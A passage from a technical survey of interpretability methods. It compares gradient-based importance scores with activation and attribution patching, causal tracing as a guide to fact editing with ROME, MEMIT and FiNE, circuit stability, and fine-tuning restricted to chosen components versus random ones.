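Here $x_0$ is the embedding of the last token, $a_i$ is what component $i$ adds at that position, and $w$ is the weight vector of the output. The direct contribution of component $i$ is $w \cdot a_i$, the projection of its current activity onto the direction that determines the reward. This calculation doesn't use a training loss or weight gradient.

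Nadaf compared the size of this contribution with the effect of activation patching for the attention block and the MLP in each of 32 layers, 64 components in all. Each patch replaced one block's activity in the run on the preferred answer with its activity from a run on a worse answer. The rank correlations were as follows.

| Type of preference | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
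| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

Each of these numbers comes from one pair of answers. Other parts of the study use about 695 pairs per model, but patching all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with ten seconds for the direct contributions. Three of the negative correlations are statistically significant over the 64 blocks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance within those pairs, but this does not show how typical the pairs are.

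In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the three largest direct contributions, with 5.60 for the last. Patching had the largest effects at the first MLP (30.31) and the second (11.53). Early blocks have low direct contributions because the measure leaves out everything a block does through later blocks, which for the first MLP is nearly everything. A gradient of the reward with respect to the same activation would include those indirect effects.

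The near-zero patching effect of the late MLPs is more puzzling. Nadaf attributes it to parallel paths that compensate, but only normalization comes after the last MLP, so no later component can compensate for it. The last MLP may add about the same amount to the scores of both answers, in which case swapping one activation for the other changes little. The comparison would then be between the size of a contribution and the size of a difference, which we wouldn't expect to agree. The early effects also need caution, because two answers have different words at the same positions, and swapping a whole block's activity between them may scramble the computation. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between better and worse answers on helpfulness in this model. ArmoRM's results are harder still to interpret because it combines 19 ratings with weights that depend on the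 prompt, and the library approximates them by their average direction.

These correlations show that a component's visible share of the output can be a bad predictor of the effect of changing that component, but I would not read them as a second measurement of Ye's gap.

### Gradients multiplied by a definite change

Other gradient scores predict interventions much better. Sun and colleagues, who moved the weights of one component at a time from a fine-tuned model into its base model, also tried a fast estimate of the result. For component $c$ it is

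$$\hat E(c) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{p \in c} \big(\theta_p^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_p^{\text{base}}\big)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p} ,$$

where $p$ runs over the component's weights, $F$ measures how far the base model's internal state matches the instruction, and $G$ is the gap in $F$ between the two models. They then compared the top of this ranking with the top of the exact one, averaged over six kinds of instruction.

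| Model | Shared among top 20 heads | Shared among top 1,000 neurons | Time for all neurons, exact | Time for all neurons, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20.4 days | 28 seconds |

In these models, two random sets of 20 heads would overlap by at most 3 per cent, and two random sets of 1,000 neurons by less than half a per cent. The estimate is therefore far better than chance, but it misses a third of the top heads and, in the largest model, half of the top neurons. Sun and colleagues use the estimate to shortlist candidates, then check them by exact patching.

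Both this score and Ye's use a weight gradient. Ye's score takes the gradient's norm, which discards the signs of the entries and refers to no particular change in the weights. This score takes the gradient of a behaviour measure instead of a training loss, and multiplies each entry by the change that fine-tuning made to that weight. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) builds an importance score by multiplying the gradient by the weight itself, which follows the same logic with removal of the weight as the change. Algebraically, the product should have an advantage over the norm, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because neither Ye's study nor Weight Patching computed both on the same model.

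Attribution patching applies the same method to activations. Zhang and Wang compared it with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of true effects. The error was 15 to 22 per cent when the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, 42 to 69 per cent on factual prompts, and 7 to 44 per cent on a task about which of two numbers is greater.

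Errors this large can leave the ranking mostly intact. For Gemma 2 2B, the error on factual prompts was 52 per cent, but exact and estimated effects put about 86 per cent of pairs of heads in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.72). The lowest correlation was 0.35, for Pythia-410M, which means that about 68 per cent of pairs were in the same order. In GPT-2's name task, the estimate found 19 of the 20 most important heads. It missed a head in layer 4 that detects repeated names. That head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by the estimate, because the estimate was less than a quarter of the true effect.

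### Averaging the gradient along the way

The standard remedy for a misleading slope is to measure it at several points. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two activations of component $i$. Then the exact patching effect is

$$\Delta_i = \int_0^1 \nabla_{a_i} M(a_i + t\,\delta_i) \cdot \delta_i \, dt ,$$

and integrated gradients approximates the integral by an average over a few values of $t$. In the earlier example, where the slope is −0.4 from 2 to 3 and zero from 3 to 5, attribution patching gave −1.2. With ten evenly spaced points, three fall in the sloping part, so the average slope is −0.12 and the estimate is −0.36, close to the true −0.4.

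For the name task in GPT-2, ten steps reduced the error Zhang and Wang measured from 18.1 to 3.3 per cent. The method requires a separate series of gradients for every head, which they estimate takes about 25 days of GPU time per task in models with eight billion weights or more. For factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the error fell only from 51.7 to 40.6 per cent, and their own curvature correction left almost the same error. Since both methods should approach the true effect as the steps get finer, the remaining error suggests very abrupt changes along the path or a problem elsewhere in the measurement.

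Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is a variant that needs less compute, which makes it practical for large surveys. It moves the whole input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and reuses each gradient for all components. But the rest of the network changes along with the component being scored, so the average no longer equals the effect of patching that component alone, however many steps the method uses.

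Using more prompts doesn't remove the errors either, because the same components tend to be misestimated each time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found in a GPT-2 example that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, and that these components were misestimated from prompt to prompt. They measured the effects exactly on a few prompts, learned each component's typical error, and subtracted it from the estimates on other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. Using the few exact measurements alone was 6 to 15 times worse, so the gradient estimates did add useful information.

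Fidelity also depends on the model, and is hard to predict. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The rank correlation was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, so the estimate has to be tested in each new model before anyone relies on it. Zhang and Wang offer a partial check that needs no patching, the ratio of the estimated curvature term to the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components with errors above one half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

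### Causal rankings vary too

A weak correlation with a causal score counts against the gradient only if the causal score is reliable, and causal scores can be computed incorrectly. An attention block's output matrix mixes the results of its heads, so zeroing part of the block's output after this step removes something from every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this mistake with the correct procedure, which zeroes a head before the mixing. On a copying task, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. With the correct procedure, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on two separate sets of data (0.974). Removing the top five heads also did more harm than removing random heads or other heads from the same layers, though the heads were not reliably specific to the task.

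Two correct causal scores can also disagree if they measure the effects of different interventions. Sun and colleagues compared activation patching with weight patching for the instruction to write in capital letters. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads that ranked highest by activation patching badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads in the base model brought little of it back. Ablating and restoring the shallow neurons that ranked highest by weight patching both had strong effects. These heads and neurons belong to connected stages of one process. When Sun and colleagues traced which neurons supply each of the top 20 heads, on average 41 to 51 per cent of those neurons, depending on the model, were also on the weight-patching list. Ye compared gradient norms only with interventions on activations, so that comparison does not show whether gradient norms agree better with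 interventions on weights.

The choice of estimate matters at least as much. Li and Subramani found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to keep the total attribution constant from layer to layer. On the same examples, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Both methods only estimate patching effects, so some of this disagreement may be estimation error rather than ambiguity in the effects themselves.

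When the method was held fixed, the circuits of heads and MLPs were quite consistent across examples. Li and Subramani took the top tenth of components for each of 1,000 examples per task and defined the task's circuit as the components that made the top tenth in at least half of the examples. For a typical model and task, this circuit contained 89 per cent of an example's own top components with EAP-IG and 78 per cent with relevance patching. For single neurons, the figures were about 4 and 5 per cent. A ranking of neurons from one prompt is therefore a very poor guide to the ranking for the next, even where the ranking of whole MLPs is steady.

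On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLPs did clearly more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. On the sixth, Boolean logic, the same components kept turning up but mattered little more than random ones, so consistency alone doesn't make a circuit important. Some of the recurring components probably do work common to many tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Only addition had strongly task-specific components. Removing those found only in its circuit eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of the accuracy on other tasks.

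Repeating a causal search can also produce a different circuit that works equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same tokens earlier. They used an algorithm that deletes connections between components if patching them makes little difference. For each model, they ran it three times on each of five sets of tokens, which differed in how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, even between runs on the same set, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

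Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. When two connections can replace each other, the algorithm has to keep one, and small differences in the data determine which. A component's absence from such a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, and an engineer who trains only the circuit may be training one of several sets of components that would work. The procedure can still detect real differences. In six small transformers that followed one of two rules depending on a cue, and used different components for each rule, the extracted circuits differed in both their connections and what they computed.

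## Fact editing: does the located layer predict where an edit succeeds?

Fact editing directly tests localization, because researchers can make the same edit in different layers and see where it works. Two widely used editors, ROME and MEMIT, edit layers chosen using causal tracing, so the test also helps assess the reasoning behind that choice.

### How causal tracing locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing together with ROME. The method runs the model three times. In the clean run, the prompt is "Paris is located in", and the experimenter saves the hidden state (the residual stream) at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embedding of "Paris", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, and the model usually loses the answer.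 The third run uses the same noisy input, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its clean version and lets the later layers continue as usual. If $\tilde x$ is the noisy prompt and $h_{t,l}$ the state at token $t$ and layer $l$, the indirect effect of that state is

$$\text{IE}_{t,l} = P\big(\text{France} \mid \tilde x,\ h_{t,l} \leftarrow h_{t,l}(x)\big) - P(\text{France} \mid \tilde x).$$

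In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the top layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once because a single layer adds too little to show a clear effect, but this makes the location less precise. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. They also restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept theirs, which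 suggests that the lowest-layer states act through the MLPs in between.

They concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up a subject's properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing should identify a region of the model, but the exact layer within it shouldn't matter much.

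### ROME and MEMIT

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. It changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP and treats that matrix as a memory in which a key $k$, the activity of the MLP's neurons, retrieves a value $v$, the MLP's output. (Vectors are columns here.) To move Paris to Italy, ROME first records the key at the last token of "Paris", averaged over several random preceding texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the rest of the model answer "Italy" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Paris is a" close to what they were. Finally, ROME writes the pair into the matrix:

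$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the key for Paris now retrieves the new value. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those keys so that other facts change as little as possible. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is a column times a row. A gradient step on a single token also has this form, but ROME calculates the full change at once instead of using gradient descent.

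Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for all but a few prompts and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. The correct answer was still more probable than the false one for 75.4 per cent of neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. After unconstrained fine-tuning of a single layer, this was true for only 40.4 per cent of neighbouring subjects.

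In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many facts with MEMIT. They traced GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion weights, with its MLPs frozen and unfrozen. The gap between the two curves shrank after layer 8, so they chose to edit layers 3 to 8. MEMIT computes the hidden state that layer 8 should have for each edited subject, then works upwards from layer 3. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent after the same number of ROME edits in sequence.

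To check the tracing results, Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at many layers and token positions. Edits generalized best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where tracing had located the facts. But the researchers averaged both the tracing effects and the edit results over many facts before comparing them.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

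Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. For many of them, the effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers from the first to the last. The rewrite score measures success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

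$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Italy}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Italy})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Italy})}.$$

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to all facts and layers together. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, while the choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent ($R^2 = 0.947$). Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer barely improved the prediction, raising the variance explained to 94.8 per cent.

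They then looked for a version of the task that tracing would predict better. "Error injection" is the ordinary edit, which changes the answer from "France" to "Italy". "Tracing reversal" trains the model to give whatever answer it gave on the noisy prompt. "Fact erasure" lowers the probability of "France", and "fact amplification" raises it. "Fact forcing" raises the probability of "France" on the noisy prompt, which has little practical use but closely matches the conditions of tracing. For each task they used ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how much any single weight could change. The table gives the $R^2$ for the choice of layer, then how much tracing added to it.

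| Task | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.756 + 0.002 | 0.775 + 0.002 | 0.947 + 0.001 | 0.677 + 0.001 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.067 + 0.000 | 0.751 + 0.001 | 0.294 + 0.015 | 0.212 + 0.006 |
| Fact erasure | 0.643 + 0.003 | 0.698 + 0.002 | 0.857 + 0.000 | 0.925 + 0.000 |
| Fact amplification | 0.383 + 0.010 | 0.424 + 0.011 | 0.880 + 0.000 | 0.905 + 0.001 |
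| Fact forcing | 0.697 + 0.027 | 0.634 + 0.032 | 0.422 + 0.003 | 0.345 + 0.009 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it added as much as 3.2 percentage points and the relationship was clearly positive at many layers. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because the other tasks have similar targets and objectives but use the clean prompt. Even in this case, an engineer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

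The result held up when they changed the details of the experiment:

- a second dataset of questions and answers, ZSRE
- a second model, GPT-2 XL
- a different causal score, zero-ablation of the MLP outputs
- wider tracing windows, and tracing effects taken only at the last subject token
- the original, unscaled measures of editing and tracing, which gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6
- scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and an average of all three scores

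They also checked the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If the null result had come from facts spread so widely that every edit hit part of them, tracing should have predicted edit success better for these 74, but it added only 0.2 points.

### How much was there to predict?

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was little variation in success for any localization method to predict. This is a serious objection to the ROME result, and it also affects how to interpret the 94.7 per cent.

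A ROME edit at the last layer should do almost nothing. ROME changes what an MLP adds at the last subject token, and only a later attention block can carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. No attention block follows the last layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports results consistent with this. In its tests of a close relative of ROME on GPT-2 XL, edits at the last layer preserved unrelated answers best on all five datasets, leaving more than 99.5 per cent of predicted tokens unchanged.

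The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that ROME's rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32 over all facts and layers. It would be 0.31 if one layer in nine scored 0 and the other eight scored 1. Nearly all of the variance that layer choice explains therefore comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. The 94.7 per cent is not evidence that the choice among the other eight layers matters for this score.

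The objection only partly applies to the fine-tuning results, because fine-tuning trains the MLP on the loss at the end of the prompt and so can change the answer even from the last layer. For ordinary edits, the choice of layer explained about three quarters of the variance, and tracing explained less than 1 per cent of the remainder. For fact forcing, tracing explained about 9 per cent of the remainder, a weak but real relationship. However, Hase and colleagues tuned every method to score highly at layer 6, so the remaining differences between facts may have been small in these results too. This would not show in $R^2$, which measures shares of the variance, not its size.

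Paraphrases provide a better test, because ROME's success on them varied much more. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance in the paraphrase score, and adding the tracing results explained another 2.4 percentage points. That gain is larger than chance would produce, but too small to be of much practical use. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the relationship with tracing was slightly negative at most layers. The ceiling therefore weakens the evidence from ROME's headline figures, but it doesn't account for the general finding that tracing poorly predicts where an edit succeeds.

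A subtler problem is that the regressions have a term for each layer but none for each fact, so they mostly compare different facts edited at the same layer. An engineer has one fact and must choose between layers. Facts that are hard to edit at every layer add noise to the comparison between facts, but not to the comparison between layers for a single fact.

Datta and colleagues edited each fact at every layer, then compared the fact's best layer, chosen with hindsight, with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. Across three models and five datasets, rewrite accuracy differed by at most 7.6 points, and in most cases by less than 2.5. Even a perfect method of locating each fact separately could therefore gain little over a well-chosen fixed layer, at least on the prompt used for the edit.

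The study by Hase and colleagues bears only partly on the gap between gradients and causal effects, because it doesn't measure gradient norms. Its fine-tuning results are the most relevant. Fine-tuning limited how far each weight could move, so success at a layer roughly measures how much a bounded change there can achieve. The gradient norm approximates the same quantity for small steps. Causal tracing hardly predicted how well fine-tuning worked at each layer.

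### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream makes this plausible. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together raise the logit of "France" by 4 relative to that of "Italy". An edit at layer 6 that ultimately lowers it by 9 changes the answer to "Italy" without editing those layers. ROME is well suited to this because it searches for a value at the chosen layer that makes the rest of the model give the new answer, which compensates for anything later layers still add in favour of the old one.

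The override hypothesis is close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues, in the ROME paper, that any middle MLP could store any fact. Hase and colleagues still find it surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, by Zhao and colleagues, as evidence that exchanging layers changes behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary exchanges do great damage. Both claims could be true if models tolerate swaps between neighbouring layers but not between distant ones. Hase and colleagues left the override hypothesis for others to test.

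If this is right, it explains why a successful edit does little to confirm a localization. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows which representations carry information about a fact while the model runs, which is a different question from where to intervene to change the answer. They still see value in tracing because it revealed the importance of the last subject token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

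### Averages and single facts

The strongest evidence for tracing comes from averages over many facts. In the layer-by-layer test by Meng and colleagues, edits generalized best in the traced region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found the same region, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, in the masked-word models LLaDA and Dream and in two ordinary models of the same size. Zeroing the MLPs and multiplying activations by their gradients also pointed to this region. Editing LLaDA and Dream was also most effective in the early-to-middle layers. These results are compatible with the null result for single facts, because tracing can find the region where most facts are easy to edit without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

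Tracing a single fact is also unreliable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for tracing and editing, the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, rewording moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These few examples don't show how common this is, but random variation in the tracing scores would push any correlation with edit success towards zero. Part of the null result may therefore come from noise in measuring where a fact is, not only from a mismatch between location and editing.

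### Neurons instead of layers

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, accept the criticism of tracing but respond with a finer localization. They argue that edits located by tracing are tied too strongly to the subject and also change its other properties. For example, after ROME changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in LLaMA-2, the model's answer for her birthplace also changed to the Czech Republic.

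Their editor, FiNE, scores each MLP neuron by multiplying its activity by how much its output weights raise the answer's logit. This score is a direct contribution, like the one Nadaf calculated for reward models. FiNE picks about 20 neurons per fact and trains a small change to their output weights. In LLaMA-2, this changes fewer than 100,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

Pan and colleagues also ran both editors without the localization step, editing randomly chosen places. Each cell below gives the percentage for the located place, then the percentage for a random one.

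| Model | Editor | New answer given | New answer given when the subject has another name | Subject's other properties unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2 → 96.2 | 74.1 → 68.6 | 37.4 → 49.1 |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8 → 85.6 | 90.6 → 60.8 | 84.2 → 85.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | ROME | 98.7 → 96.8 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 49.1 → 62.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | FiNE | 99.9 → 98.9 | 89.8 → 73.9 | 92.6 → 89.4 |
| LLaMA-3 | ROME | 99.4 → 96.1 | 74.6 → 72.6 | 41.9 → 55.7 |
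| LLaMA-3 | FiNE | 100.0 → 100.0 | 89.6 → 79.0 | 90.5 → 84.1 |

With random locations, ROME did only slightly worse on the first two tests and preserved the subject's other properties better. But the located layer did matter for fluency. ROME's score for varied, non-repetitive text fell from 600 to 516 in GPT-J when the locations were random, with similar drops in the other two models.

When the prompt uses another name for the subject, editing random neurons instead of the ones FiNE locates lowers its score by 11 to 30 points. The choice of neurons matters much less for protecting other properties, which was the main reason for developing FiNE. Even with random neurons, FiNE protects them far better than ROME does, so most of that advantage must come from how it edits, probably because it changes so few weights, and not from finding the right neurons.

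When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to a single layer of LLaMA-2, it gave the new answer at least 99 per cent of the time at each of the five layers they tried. Layer 5, the one ROME edits, was the worst both at carrying the edit over to other names for the subject and at leaving the subject's other properties unchanged. Layer 20 scored about 13 points higher on both. The best place to edit depends on the editor as well as the model. FiNE's own localization mostly picks neurons in higher layers than ROME's.

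Editing smaller units doesn't guarantee success. The older "knowledge neurons" method picks neurons by a gradient-based score, and in the same comparison the edited models gave the new answer slightly less often than unedited ones. The method also edits the weights crudely, by adding scaled word embeddings to them, so we can't attribute its failure to the gradient-based score alone. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) instead edits groups of related neurons across layers, and reports better accuracy than mainstream editing methods.

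### Choosing layers in 2026

Researchers now often cite the result of Hase and colleagues, but they still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces each model separately and gives MEMIT the block of layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a setting copied from the base model could miss the traced region. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to edit different forms of a rule in different layers. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for worked instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, skips tracing and uses ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. The researchers who edited masked diffusion models traced them first, but then chose the layers by measuring edits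 directly.

Comparisons of these options give tracing modest support. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for editing the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the success rate to 96.0 per cent but lowered the generalization score from 93.3 to 91.1. Datta and colleagues found that editing traced layers worked better than editing random ones, but that other layers sometimes worked much better still. On a dataset of biographies, editing the traced layer of GPT-2 XL gave a rewrite accuracy of 68.9 per cent, compared with 82.6 per cent for the best fixed layer.

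To find good layers without trying them all, Datta and colleagues use gradients. For layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, they add up over a sample of facts

$$\phi_l = \sum_{\text{facts}} \nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}(\text{old answer}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}(\text{new answer}),$$

discard layers with outlying scores, and edit the layer with the highest remaining one. In the biography example, this raised rewrite accuracy to 74.8 per cent, about two fifths of the way from the traced layer to the best one. Over four datasets and three editors in GPT-2 XL, the average gain over tracing on a combined score was 1.9 per cent.

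A training signal can therefore guide editing better than a causal score, but the size of the gradient alone is not enough. Datta and colleagues justify their score by showing that, to first order, a high value guarantees that a small weight change will suffice. But under the same approximation, the gradient norm for the new answer gives the exact size of the smallest sufficient change, so this argument supports the norm at least as well as their score. In their experiments, however, a version of the score that used only the gradient for the new answer did worse than the full score. SaLEM, an older method that also ranks layers by gradients, did much worse than tracing on those four datasets but better than both tracing and the new score on a fifth.

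The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. Datta and colleagues tested the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 on ZSRE and found that the best layer was 18 for the edited prompt, 40 for paraphrases, 11 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged and 22 for questions that require reasoning from the new fact.

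## Training confined to chosen parts, compared with random parts

The fact-editing studies mostly compare one layer with another. Other experiments compare a chosen set of components with a random set. The experimenter ranks the components by some rule, trains only the top-ranked ones, and then repeats the training with the same number of randomly picked components. If the random set does just as well, choosing components by the rule did not improve the result.

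This random-region control rules out two other explanations of a good result. Training any small part of a large model may be enough to teach it the task, and freezing the rest may limit damage to other abilities. A random set of the same size would benefit from both effects too, so any remaining difference should come from the choice of components.

Comparing chosen parts with random parts is a fair test only if the two sets are otherwise alike. An MLP has far more weights than an attention head, so experimenters should match the number of weights as well as the number of components. They should tune the learning rate separately for each set, since a rate that works for one may fail for the other. They should also draw several random sets, because a single one may do unusually well by chance. The result also depends on what they measure after training, and differences in what the studies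 measured explain much of the apparent conflict between them.

### Choosing layers by the size of their gradients

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that had to adapt to new data with few labelled examples. The usual practice was to retrain the last few layers or the whole network. Lee and colleagues instead used what they called surgical fine-tuning, training a few neighbouring layers anywhere in the network and freezing the others. Most of their networks had three or four blocks of layers and a final classification layer, and they trained each of these alone.

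On every dataset, training one well-chosen block beat training the whole model, but the best block depended on how the data had changed. The first block was best for blurred or noisy images. A middle block was best when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables in the class "vegetables". The last layer was best when the relation between features and labels had changed.

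A two-layer network $f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, shows why. Suppose a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is invertible. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the corruption exactly, while retraining $v$ may fail because $B$ has already discarded information needed for the answer. If instead the inputs stay the same and every correct output doubles, doubling $v$ is enough. Lee and colleagues also prove that, with few examples, training both layers can do worse than training only the first, because the second layer changes to fit the examples and no longer suits other inputs. In their image experiments, the advantage of training one block shrank as the number of examples grew.

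Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues tried a training-signal score, the relative gradient norm:

$$\text{RGN}_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_i \rVert}.$$

They compute this score for every weight matrix and bias vector in each pass through the data, rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, and multiply the learning rate by the result, so parts with a low score barely change. Because they recalculate the score during training, it depends less on the model's initial state than a single gradient taken at the start does. The table gives accuracy after adaptation, in per cent.

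| Change in the data | Train everything | Gradient rule | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-C) | 79.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 50.7 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| New subgroups (Living-17) | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| New subgroups (Entity-30) | 79.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Renumbered classes (CIFAR-Flip) | 85.9 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| Misleading correlation removed (Waterbirds) | 88.0 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
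| Misleading correlation removed (CelebA) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

On average, the gradient rule scored 0.8 points higher than training everything, and the best block scored 2.8 points higher. The rule never did worse than training everything, but it missed most of the available improvement when the change concerned the labels. A second gradient score, which measures how consistent the gradient is across examples, did much worse, reaching only 17.3 per cent with renumbered classes.

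Dividing by the size of the weights also makes the score more sensitive to how a model stores a function. In the earlier example of a weight stored as a product $uv$, the rescaling that raised the gradient for $u$ tenfold raises the ratio for $u$ a hundredfold.

Lee and colleagues also tested the gradient rule in a case where they knew which part was at fault. They added random noise to one block of a trained classifier, then retrained the blocks one at a time. With noise in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for retraining everything and between 33.7 and 68.8 per cent for retraining any other single part. The gradient rule assigned the highest learning rates to the damaged block and reached at least 92 per cent accuracy wherever the noise was. So a gradient score can find the part that causes a fault. This is a favourable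 case, though, because the damage that causes the errors is also what training has to undo. A healthy model that has to learn something new may not contain such a part.

Even here, when retraining one part repaired the model, the fault wasn't always in that part. With noise in the last layer, retraining the third block gave 92.0 per cent, and retraining the last layer itself gave 91.8 per cent.

### Learning which heads to adjust

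With four or five blocks, an experimenter can try them all. With hundreds of attention heads this is impractical, and random sets have to stand in for the alternatives. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, made this comparison for language models. Let $z_h$ be the activity of head $h$ before its output matrix. Their method has two stages:

$$z_h \leftarrow (1 + A_h) \odot z_h, \qquad \text{then} \qquad z_h \leftarrow z_h + v_h .$$

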